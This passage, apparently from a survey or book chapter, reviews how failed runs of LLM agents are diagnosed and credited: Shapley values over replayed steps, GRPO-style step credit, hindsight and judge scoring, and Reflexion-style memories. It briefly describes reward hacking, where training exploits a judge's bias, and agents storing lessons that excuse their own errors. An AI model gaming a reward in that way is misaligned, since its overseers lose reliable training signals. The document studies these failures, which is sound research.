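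*MCP-Persona* (2026) describes checking a simulated tool by giving it and the real tool the same starting state and comparing their replies. The weaker simulator in that test returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific codes. An agent that needs the specific code to recover would fail in the simulator, and a critic could then blame the agent for overlooking information it never received.

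## Dividing credit among several steps

Even a replay that reproduces every condition tests only one correction at a time. If a run contains two errors, such as using the wrong policy and the wrong account, testing each correction alone may suggest that neither error caused the failure, or that each caused all of it.

### Two errors in the refund run

Suppose the refund agent again opens last year's policy at step 2, and at step 3 looks up the order of another customer with the same name. If we correct only the policy, the agent calculates 10 percent of the wrong order, and if we correct only the order, it calculates 15 percent of the right one. Suppose also that it passes 10 percent of replays when we correct neither mistake or only one, and 90 percent when we correct both.

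Correcting step 2 alone does not change the success rate, and neither does correcting step 3 alone. Each step has a causal repair of zero, although the two mistakes together lower the success rate from 0.9 to 0.1.

Now suppose that the namesake's order dates from last year, so it fits the old policy, and that the agent compares the two dates before paying. If it had opened either the current policy or the right order, the dates would not have matched, and it would have gone back and found the other mistake. Correcting either step now raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9, and correcting both does no better. Testing each step separately therefore credits each with 0.8, for a total of 1.6, which is twice the improvement available.

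### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Applying it to a failed run means correcting the steps one after another, measuring how much each correction improves the result, and averaging each step's improvement over every possible order.

Let *v*(*S*) be the success rate when the tester corrects the steps in the set *S* and leaves the others alone. With *n* steps under suspicion, the Shapley value of step *i* is

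*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in *S* come before *i*. Two steps have only two orders:

| Case | Order of correction | Step 2 adds | Step 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections needed | 2, then 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both corrections needed | 3, then 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
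| Either correction enough | 2, then 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either correction enough | 3, then 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each step averages 0.4 in both cases. The values always add up to the total improvement, here 0.8. Zhang's survey lists two other attractive properties of the method: steps that contribute equally get equal credit, and a step that never changes anything gets none.

But the shop has to fix both faults in one case and can choose between them in the other, and a pair of 0.4s does not tell it which case it has. The four success rates do. One can also combine them into a measure of interaction:

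*v*({2, 3}) − *v*({2}) − *v*({3}) + *v*(∅)

This comes to 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8 when the agent needs both corrections, and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 when either one is enough. Anyone who reports Shapley values for a failure should report this number too.

The other difficulty is the number of replays. A run of *n* steps has 2ⁿ possible sets of steps to correct, and each set needs several replays. That is 64 sets for the six-step refund run and more than 70 billion billion for a run of 66 steps, the average length in ReplayRCA.

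### Estimating the shares by resampling

*Causal Agent Replay*, from June 2026, describes software that offers both a single-step test and an estimate of Shapley values. The software treats a run as a causal model in which each action depends on what the agent has read, each tool result depends on the action, and the outcome depends on all of them. A tester can resample an action from the same agent, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. The agent then makes all later decisions again.

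The single-step test redraws one step, along with every step after it, and measures how the failure rate changes. In the refund run with only the policy mistake, rereading the ticket at step 1 would seem to help, because the agent then gets another chance to choose a policy at step 2. The size of the effect therefore cannot identify the mistake. The software names the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, assuming that the agent had committed itself to the outcome after that step. Redrawing step 1 or step 2 sometimes prevents the failure in the refund run, but redrawing the arithmetic does not, so the rule would name step 2.

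That answer depends on how many replays the tester runs. The refund agent notices the date on the old policy about one time in five, so redrawing step 3 also makes a few failed runs succeed. With enough replays, the interval for step 3 would exclude zero as well, and the rule would pick a later step. The answer also depends on how much the agent's choices vary. An agent that always opens the first policy in the list will open last year's again on every redraw, so step 2 will get no blame.

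To compute the Shapley values, the software keeps the steps in a set *S* at their recorded actions and redraws the rest, so *v*(*S*) is now the failure rate under those conditions. It samples random orders of the steps, pairs each order with its reverse, and stops when it reaches its budget. It runs new replays for every order because reusing old ones would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

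The validation uses small artificial models with a known answer. One of them fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total for the two steps is 1 − *q*² = 0.91, which makes *q*, the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, 0.3. The failure rate is then 0.09 with both steps redrawn, 0.3 with one kept and 1 with both kept, so each step's exact share is

½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

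The software estimated a credit of 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second, and nearly zero for a third, irrelevant step, for a total of 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time would give the first step 0.91 and the second 0.70, which together far exceed that total. On a second artificial model, in which one of three steps was pivotal, the single-step rule identified that step.

These tests show that the software does the arithmetic correctly. They involve no language model and no real failure with a known cause, and with only three steps, they are little help in estimating how many replays a 50-step run would need. They also avoid a problem that would arise in real runs. If step 2 is redrawn and the agent opens the current policy, but step 5 stays at "pay 30 euros", the agent pays an amount that nothing in its new history supports. The average includes such runs, although the agent would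 hardly ever produce one.

### One score for every step

Training an agent takes thousands of runs, so replaying each one this way would be impractical. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) still argues that an action's credit should reflect its causal effect on the reward. Of the methods tested on a small problem, only the paper's own gave the first action more credit when the reward came from skill than when it came from luck.

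Common practice is much cruder. In group-based reinforcement learning, the agent tries the same task several times, and the training program compares the results. The best-known version is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It gives every step of run *i* the same credit, called the advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts and passes two. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every step of a passing run gets +1.73 and every step of a failing run gets −0.58. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. If the agent opens the current policy but then looks up the namesake's order, the run fails, and the correct step of opening that policy gets −0.58 like every other step.

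Over many runs, these errors in credit partly cancel. Suppose four of the eight runs opened the current policy and two of those passed. The advantages for that choice then add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, and those for opening the old policy add up to 4 × −0.58 = −2.31. Uniform credit can therefore teach the agent the right choice, but slowly, and only if some attempts succeed. When all eight fail, every advantage is zero. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that at the start of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the first 16 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and on 14 of 16 in WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

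Most of the methods for refining this credit use these two environments. They keep the outcome score and add a correction for each step.

### Judging steps with hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent itself as the judge. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the agent's prompt and measures how probable the agent now finds each action it took. It divides this probability, *h*ₜ, by the average over the run, and multiplies the result by the reward *G*ₜ, which shrinks slightly with every step still to come:

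*Q*ₜ = (*h*ₜ / average *h*) × *G*ₜ

If three actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, dividing each by their average of 0.7 gives ratios of 1.29, 0.43 and 1.29. The middle action, perhaps a detour, gets less credit than the other two. HCAPO limits how extreme the ratios can be. In successful runs, it also sets any negative correction to zero, so that a step that may have helped is not penalised because of a doubtful judgement.

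The method helps little with failed runs. A failed run has zero reward, so *Q*ₜ is zero for every step regardless of the ratio, and a good step still gets the same value as the mistake that caused the failure.

The reward here doesn't use a written explanation, so the critic cannot invent one, but it can still misplace credit. The theory behind HCAPO compares an action's probability given the outcome with its probability without that knowledge. Tan and colleagues replace the probability without that knowledge with the run's average probability, which is easier to compute. A routine closing e-mail may be almost certain whether or not the outcome is known, so it should earn no extra credit. But HCAPO gives it extra credit because its probability is above the run's average.

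A separate judge can score failed runs too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, used a decision model called JEV, which answers a question with a probability instead of text. They varied what JEV saw and what they asked it, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the scores. The table gives the trained agent's success rates in percent.

| What the judge saw | What it had to answer | ALFWorld | WebShop |
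|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, GRPO only | – | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| The run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| The run up to the action | Did this action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| The whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| The whole run | Did this action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |

Seeing the rest of the run helped most when the judge was asked whether the action helped, not whether the task would succeed. Once the judge has read to the end, the answer to the question about success is the same for every step. In recorded ALFWorld runs, when JEV was asked about success, it scored actions that completed part of the task only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing. When it was asked whether the action helped, the difference was 0.36. JEV completed only 42.9 percent of the ALFWorld tasks when acting as the agent, so a judge need not be good at a task to teach it.

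JEV's individual judgements can still be wrong. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug in cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. Judging only from the run so far, JEV gave the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. With the whole run visible, it raised the score for opening the microwave to 0.76, but it still gave the placement 0.60, more than the 0.50 for taking the mug back out. The training program adds half the difference between a score and the group's average to the action's credit, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat a mistake that scores above average.

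Fan and colleagues used the same judge and found that training on sensible scores can still make an agent behave badly. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so JEV rightly scored its purchases low and its searches high. When the program compared each step with all the others, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it cannot succeed without buying something. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They also tried replacing the judge with a simple rule that gave full marks to any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. Under this rule, the ALFWorld agent looked around and checked its belongings more often. After 60 rounds, it succeeded on 11.4 percent of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1 percent for plain GRPO and 72.1 percent with JEV.

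An occasional misjudgement does limited harm, because the agent sees thousands of scores. A habitual one is worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise

and describes reward hacking as training that raises the bias term instead of the true reward. Noise tends to average out, but bias does not. A judge that blamed arithmetic whenever a refund was wrong would steadily teach the agent to avoid calculating. A probability also contains no quotation or reason that anyone could look up. The outcome score limits the damage, and Liu and colleagues recommend testing a judge on recorded runs before training with it, which costs little.

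### Tracing credit back from the checker

The program that checks the outcome often contains several tests, and training normally discards all but the final verdict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the separate tests to decide which steps deserve credit. For a flight booking, these might be that a booking exists, that it is within budget and that it follows the right route. The method works as follows:

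1. An engineer writes an adapter that exposes the separate tests, and confirms that together they reproduce the original verdict.
2. The program links an action to a test only if the log shows that the action changed, revealed or finalised the fact being tested.
3. In a run that did worse than its group, it looks for a small set of tests whose repair would raise the score. In a run that did better, it looks for tests whose loss would lower the score.
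4. It divides a limited amount of extra credit or blame among the actions linked to those tests.

If the evidence is incomplete, the program leaves the uniform credit unchanged. This method is the best protected of these against invented causes because it does not need a language model to explain anything. But an engineer can still link an action to the wrong test. Li and colleagues also state that a link makes an action eligible for credit but does not prove that the action was necessary.

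In the refund run, the failed test checks the amount, which was set by the payment at step 5. The method would assign the blame to step 5, where the failure is visible, unless the adapter also recorded which document supplied the rate. The adapters in the study took 6.5 to 11.5 hours each to write. The method cannot help when the verdict comes from a judge's overall impression.

### Discounting noisy comparisons

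Another way to assign credit to steps is to find moments when several runs were in exactly the same situation and compare how those runs ended. GiGPO, a widely used refinement of GRPO, does this. The comparison is noisy because the ending also depends on everything the agent did afterwards.

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from WebShop. Two runs reached the same product page, and both correctly clicked on the "three meat" flavour. One finished the purchase in 8 steps, while the other went through extra pages and finished in 23. Because GiGPO values a later reward less, it gave the same click a credit of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

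AdaStep multiplies each comparison by a weight between 0 and 1:

*w* = (variance between actions) / (variance between actions + average variance within an action)

Suppose half of the refund runs open the current policy and half open the old one, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The variance between the two choices is 0.16 and the variance within each is 0.09, so the weight is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. If the success rates were 0.6 and 0.4, the variances would be 0.01 and 0.24, and the weight would fall to 0.04. The method gives a comparison little weight when later luck, rather than the choice of action, explains most of the variation in results.

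With these weights, the two clicks got +1.07 and +0.35. In another case, an agent had to cool a pot but washed it instead in four runs, one of which still succeeded through later steps. The credit for washing in that run fell from +4.13 to +0.86, which is better but still positive.

AdaStep uses only recorded results, so a critic's explanation can't affect the reward. A useless action can still get credit if it appears in runs that succeeded by luck. The weight also requires at least two different actions in the same situation, each tried at least twice. Where this requirement isn't met, Wang and colleagues keep the full, noisy comparison because it gave the best results of the three options they tried.

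### When a written diagnosis becomes a penalty

The penalties in *My FAULT* are the most exposed to invented causes because they come from the agent's written diagnoses of its own runs. Each diagnosis must name a type of error, a step and an exact quotation from that step. If the quotation isn't there, the program discards the claim. The model that taught the agent to write diagnoses reported 14,484 errors, and 95.4 percent of them passed this check.

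This check would not catch a real but harmless error, so the program also estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Suppose the estimates are −2 for opening an outdated document, −0.5 for an unnecessary lookup and +0.1 for a long greeting. The program converts these into penalty weights of 1, 0.25 and 0. In a run with one error of each type, the outdated document gets 80 percent of the penalty, the lookup 20 percent and the greeting none.

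The total penalty always stays below the difference in reward between success and failure. Training also does not directly reward or punish the text of the diagnosis, so the agent cannot raise its reward just by reporting fewer errors. These are sensible precautions, but the penalties for different errors measure their association with failure. If agents tend to repeat calculations after opening the wrong policy, repeated calculations will be associated with failure and be penalized, even though they do no harm.

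### What the higher scores show

The table compares GRPO with the four methods that refine how it assigns credit without a written diagnosis, all on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Each cell gives the success rate in percent before and after the refinement.

| Study | Source of the step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The agent's own hindsight | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
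| Liu and colleagues | A decision model that sees the whole run | 77.6 → 83.8 | 66.1 → 73.6 |
| Li and colleagues | The checker's separate tests | 77.6 → 93.7 | 66.1 → 83.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted comparisons of identical situations | 80.5 → 97.7 | 66.1 → 82.4 |

The gains are large, but small differences between the rows mean little because the studies differ in details such as how many steps the agent may take. GiGPO is a harder baseline to beat than GRPO. It scored 90.8 percent on ALFWorld in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, so HCAPO is less than one point ahead. AdaStep beat GiGPO by about five points on each of the two benchmarks, but by only half a point on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments.

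An agent might improve even when credit goes to the wrong steps, because extra credit can give the training program something to work with when every attempt fails, or discourage idle steps. Two tests show that where the credit goes also matters. In a placebo test, Li and colleagues kept the checker's tests but linked them to actions at random. Success fell to 79.4 percent on ALFWorld and 67.3 percent on WebShop, barely above GRPO. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test of a method that decides, for each step, how far to trust the comparison of identical situations. Shuffling those decisions among the steps of a run lowered success on ALFWorld from 96.9 to 88.5 percent.

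Credit does not have to be very accurate for an agent to learn from it. When Li and colleagues gave the credit for each test to the nearest action in time, without any evidence that the action was involved, the agent still reached 88.0 percent on ALFWorld and 77.1 percent on WebShop. This rule preserved almost two-thirds of the gain over GRPO. The agent in *My FAULT* succeeded on 91.0 percent of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.6 percent for GRPO from the same starting point. Yet the most heavily penalized step matched an independent judge's choice of the decisive step in only 82 of 300 failed training runs. The judge was a language model reading the log, so some of the disagreements may be its own mistakes.

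To test credits directly, researchers can compare them with what happens when the agent acts differently. Wang and colleagues came closest to this. They split recorded WebShop results into two parts and found that AdaStep's credits from one part matched the average effects of the same actions in the other more closely than GiGPO's did. Zhang's survey sets a stricter standard, comparing each credit with the result of replaying the step. The shop could do this for a sample of refund runs. Replaying step 4 would show that penalizing its correct arithmetic was an error, however well the trained agent performs.

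## Letting agents learn from explanations

Training an agent on credit assigned to individual steps takes thousands of runs and access to the model's weights. An agent can also learn without either, by reading an explanation of its last failure before it tries again. A wrong explanation then affects the next attempt directly, instead of being averaged with other runs.

### Fail, reflect, try again

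Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known version of this idea. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, describe how it works:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a simple rule or another language model, and it only has to return a pass or a fail.
3. After a failure, a language model, usually the same one, reads the record and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next.
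4. The reflection joins the earlier ones in the agent's memory, the task starts again from the beginning, and the agent reads the memory before acting.

The loop never changes the model's weights. In the original work, it raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, from 80.1 to 91.0 percent. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment, the score rose from 81.7 to 89.4 percent. On 100 hard questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the original work raised GPT-3.5's score from 34 to 51 percent, while Ozer and colleagues got a rise from 32 to 44 percent.

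The model can introduce a wrong cause when it writes the reflection. Suppose the refund agent writes, "I miscalculated the percentage. Next time, check the arithmetic twice." On its second attempt, it opens last year's policy again, calculates 15 percent of 200 euros twice, and pays 30 euros. The check returns "fail", which doesn't contradict the reflection. Because the new record shows the agent rechecking its arithmetic, the next reflection will probably be about arithmetic too.

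A lucky success can make things worse by seeming to confirm a wrong explanation. The refund agent notices the date on the old policy about one time in five, so it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five more attempts. If it did pass, the advice about arithmetic would seem to have worked.

A reflection can even lead an agent to solve a different task. In one programming problem that Ozer and colleagues examined, a function named "double_the_difference" had to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the reflection described the function as one that should double the difference of the elements in the list. The agent rewrote the whole program to do that, which left it further from the goal than its first attempt.

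A faulty check can also mislead an agent. In another run, the agent correctly answered a question about a Californian brewery with "Stone Brewing Co", but the check compared this with "Stone Brewing" and marked it wrong. There was no mistake for the agent to find by reflecting on the failure. By the fifth attempt, it was searching for lists of breweries and ran out of actions without answering.

Ozer and colleagues' remedy is to have several critics with different instructions debate each failure, while a judge combines their views into one reflection. With GPT-3.5, this raised the HotPotQA score from 44 to 47 percent, a gain of three questions, and the HumanEval score from 76.4 to 82.6 percent, at about three times the cost. The HumanEval gain may come partly from an extra attempt, since the debate set-up allowed three tries at each programming problem and their standard Reflexion set-up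 allowed two.

### A mug remembered as a tomato

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) measured how long wrong reflections can last. It uses the term "memory confabulation" for a false account that an agent stores and keeps acting on, even though the environment states the correct task at the start of every attempt. The data are public logs of Reflexion, in which GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of these tasks.

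To find memories that had stopped changing, they calculated a repetition rate for each task:

repetition rate = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

A memory counted as frozen if the rate was at least 0.5, which was the case for 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts for those tasks and 1.5 for the others.

None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen memories named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

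Frozen memories might be a sign of hard tasks, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before every attempt. In two tasks, the agent succeeded on its first attempt. It had needed 7 and 8 attempts with its memory, so the memory had clearly been harmful there. In the other 14, the agent failed ten times without memory, and the researchers conclude that these tasks were too hard for it anyway.

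That conclusion is doubtful, because the paper contradicts itself about the original runs. It says that none of the 16 succeeded within ten attempts, but its table lists the number of attempts needed as below ten for 12 of them. The figures of 7 and 8 attempts for the two harmful cases come from the same table. If the table is right, the old agent had a frozen memory and solved ten tasks that the new runs couldn't solve without one. It would also be strange for an agent to solve so many tasks without ever naming the right object in its reflections. The agent may have ignored its memory, or the study may have matched some logs to the wrong tasks.

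Dixit and colleagues then used a short program to find the agent's mistakes instead of asking the agent to find them. The program picked out every action that had returned "Nothing happens", along with actions that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the reflection prompt. The agent now named the right object in 134 of 156 reflections, or 86 percent, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. It solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without memory. In the extra task, which was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, the agent had previously been following a search route from a different room layout.

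The new prompt also repeated the task description, so the agent may have named the right object just because the description included its name. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the extracted failures.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old. When the researchers gave the 16 tasks to GPT-4o-mini, a newer but also dated model, all 142 of its reflections named the right object. It still solved only two tasks, and its repetition rate was 0.53. Its reflections were numbered plans, which led to a new kind of mistake: in one task, the agent entered lines of the plan as game actions for nine attempts in a row. A stronger model may therefore remember the task correctly and still learn little from its reflections.

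The researchers think the problem arises because the agent is told only whether it passed or failed. Memories froze in 55 of 67 WebShop tasks, where the agent learned only how its purchase had turned out, but in only 4 of 23 programming problems, where it saw which test had failed. This explanation is plausible, although shopping and programming differ in other ways too. A trial on the four frozen programming problems was inconclusive. The agent solved two of them both before and after the change, and the only new success came on a first attempt, before any reflection existed.

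### Mistakes stored as advice

A Reflexion memory normally covers one task. Other agents keep lessons for later tasks, so a wrong lesson can cause harm beyond the run that produced it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that recommends or excuses it. Suppose an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for changing a reservation. The agent tries one, the system rejects it, and the agent concludes that it did things in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try the certificate again.

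Their remedy is to review each lesson before storing it. Two different models attempt a task twice each. A third model compares the records of all four attempts and proposes lessons, stating when each one applies. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and it is stored only if both approve.

Human annotators checked lessons from a set of retail tasks for the trap, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found it in 22 percent of the lessons that an agent had written from a single run and stored directly, 11 percent of those from the best earlier method, which compares four runs by the same model, and 5 percent of those produced with the review. The paper doesn't report how many lessons the annotators read, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

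The vote was a good filter. Of every 100 proposed lessons, 80 were correct and 20 were wrong. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson kept about 66 of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones, while either reviewer alone would have let through six to eight wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the memories on tasks that had not been used to create them, in three kinds of customer service. The agent succeeded 76.4 percent of the time without memories, 76.5 percent with ordinary reflection, which stores lessons directly from single runs, and 85.1 percent with the full procedure. Comparing several runs probably produced most of that gain, because leaving out the vote lowered success on the retail tasks only from 88.6 to 87.1 percent.

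In their most informative experiment, they found cases where the agent had received a lesson from memory that people had confirmed was a trap. They then ran the same cases with that one lesson left in, removed or corrected, and kept the rest of the memory the same.

| Lesson in memory | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original, wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
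| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each row covers 60 runs. Agents did worse with a false lesson than with none, and better with a true one. Zhu and colleagues selected cases that involved a bad lesson, so the effect on an average task would be smaller. The reviewers read the records but don't rerun anything, and since they are the models that attempted the task, they may share the misunderstanding they are supposed to catch.

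### When wrong feedback does no visible harm

If a false explanation misleads an agent, false feedback should make it worse. Research on rewriting prompts suggests that this often doesn't happen.

In one popular method, a critic comments on how a model's answers should improve, and a language model rewrites the prompt accordingly. Its developers call these comments "textual gradients", after the gradients that show how to adjust a neural network's weights. If the comparison were accurate, comments based on wrong answers would push the prompt in the wrong direction.

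Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested automatic prompt optimisation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used hard science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operations. Each optimisation worked through 30 training questions in batches of three. Some runs used the correct answers, and others used deliberately wrong ones. They ran each basic version 30 times, but ran a more expensive version, which kept a new prompt only if it scored better on separate validation questions, just five times.

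Training on wrong answers didn't significantly lower accuracy on any of the three sets of questions. A single comparison had a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) with 30 runs, but only a 12 percent chance with five. Each set of questions had four comparisons, and the chance that at least one would detect an effect of that size was 96 percent. Wrong answers therefore probably didn't do large harm consistently, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

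Leaving out the answer key did lower accuracy on the liar puzzles. Melcer and colleagues think the comments mainly teach general habits, such as reasoning step by step, keeping within the length limit and not giving up too soon. A critic can suggest these habits even when the answer key is wrong, as long as it has some indication that the model's answers are unsatisfactory.

In one case, a false critique led to one of the best prompts. The model had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. A critic without the answer key claimed that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. Later comments turned this claim into a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers and that the model must not settle for "unknown". The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the model said "unknown" far too often. Prompts based on the true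 answers gave milder and more accurate advice, which the model often failed to follow.

### Another try without an explanation

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions of a kind psychologists use. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models wrote had to have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and it could not be copied from existing tests of this kind.

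When a question failed, the model wrote about the failure and tried again. In three conditions it had the help of keywords, instructions or an explanation, and in a fourth it was only told to replace the question. The share of valid questions rose on average from 23 to 44 percent. It could not have fallen, because questions that passed the first time still counted.

The plain retry did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. The explanation did best overall, recovering roughly one more question, but its advantage wasn't significant in six of the eight models individually. With eight sessions per model, only a large advantage would have been detectable. When the second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first in 85 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent expected by chance. One model chose a famous riddle about lily pads, with the incorrect explanation that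 it was not part of the existing tests. On the second attempt, it chose the riddle again with the same explanation.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and writing trick questions is quite different from running a shop. Still, Luan and colleagues' study of repairs supports the same conclusion. Restarting a failed task without guidance fixed slightly more failures than self-criticism or a separate critic's advice did.

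### Evidence that the content matters

The best test of whether an explanation's content matters is to swap it for another. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *SRPO* while training an 8-billion-parameter model. The model attempts a problem, writes a short reflection, and then tries again without seeing it. The training program calculates how probable each token of the new attempt would have been with the reflection in the prompt. Training favours the tokens that the reflection makes more likely, so the model learns to act as if it had read the reflection. This method changes the model's weights, as step rewards do, but swapping explanations is just as useful for testing memories.

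In the main control, each problem came with a reflection of nearly the same length about a different problem. The table shows success rates in percent on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and on WebShop.

| Text in the prompt during training | AIME'24 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the same problem | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| The same reflection with its words shuffled | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Reflection on another problem | 66.5 | 55.8 |
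| The same general advice for every problem | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Only whether the first attempt was correct | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| Nothing | 65.8 | 54.2 |

Seven points is only about two of the competition's 30 problems, but WebShop shows the same pattern. A reflection on another problem hardly helped, and general advice helped only a little more, so the gain didn't come from having more text in the prompt.

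This control varies whether the reflection is relevant, not whether it is true. A reflection on the right problem can misdiagnose the failure and still contain useful information. In Liu and colleagues' example of a matched reflection, the problem is about the area of a triangle, and the reflection gives the base and height, then works out the area. Anyone who reads it can solve the problem, whatever the original mistake was.

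In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent only on its own explanations of past runs. This raised its success rate on new tasks from 44.2 to 49.2 percent. When the explanations focused on more direct solutions, later runs became about 13 percent shorter. The content of the explanations evidently affected behaviour, but these results don't show how many of the explanations were right.

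### How often to show a reflection

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain retries on two kinds of web task. Both conditions shared the same first attempt and allowed six attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. MiniWoB consists of small exercises in using web pages.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
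|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Reflexion helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third. Its largest gain was 16 points (95 percent interval: 8 to 25), for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, so reflection can clearly beat a retry. Two newer memory methods that the researchers adapted to these tasks also beat retries in some settings and did worse in others.

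In a second experiment, the agent always wrote reflections but saw them only part of the time. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 HotPotQA questions. On HotPotQA, the agent answered 36 percent of the questions on its first attempt. After five attempts, it had answered 49 percent if it always saw its reflections and 50 percent if it never did. Retries alone therefore gained 14 points, about as much as the whole gain from Reflexion in Ozer and colleagues' repetition with GPT-3.5. (The original Reflexion work did include a comparison with repeated attempts.)

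On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1 percent of tasks when it always saw its reflections, 74.6 percent when it never did, and 81.3 percent when it saw them before three in four attempts on average. The experiment doesn't establish a best rate for showing reflections, because only one of the six comparisons that Bai and colleagues report with intervals clearly differs from zero. In that comparison, success averaged over all six attempts was 7.1 points higher with reflections shown three times in four than with none, with an interval of 0.9 to 13.3.

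Reflections and plain retries helped the agent solve different ALFWorld tasks. When it was always shown its reflections, the agent solved 15 tasks that it missed with plain retries, while plain retries let it solve 13 that it missed with reflections. So an agent that commits to one explanation of its failure can miss tasks it would have solved by starting afresh.

Bai and colleagues also counted how often the agent repeated exactly the same actions after a failure. On ALFWorld, it did so in 10.9 percent of attempts when it had just seen its reflections and in 37.6 percent when it hadn't. None of the 304 exact repetitions succeeded, while 137 of the 704 changed attempts did. A reflection, even a false one, may therefore help just by getting the agent to do something different.

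Their own method considers several explanations at once. After each failure, a language model lists possible plans and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one shopping task, the agent had selected the right shade of foundation but bought the wrong product. The model assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the current product's options, and none to buying the same thing again. The next attempt succeeded. This method beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though in two of them the interval for the gain includes zero.

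### Separating a true diagnosis from a second chance

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting a false lesson helped a good deal, whereas Melcer and colleagues found no significant harm from wrong answers. These results are compatible. A prompt used for hundreds of different questions mostly collects general habits, and a critic can recommend a good habit even when its reasoning is wrong. But a lesson about whether travel certificates are valid determines what the agent does whenever it retrieves that lesson. The truth of an explanation probably matters more when its advice is more specific.

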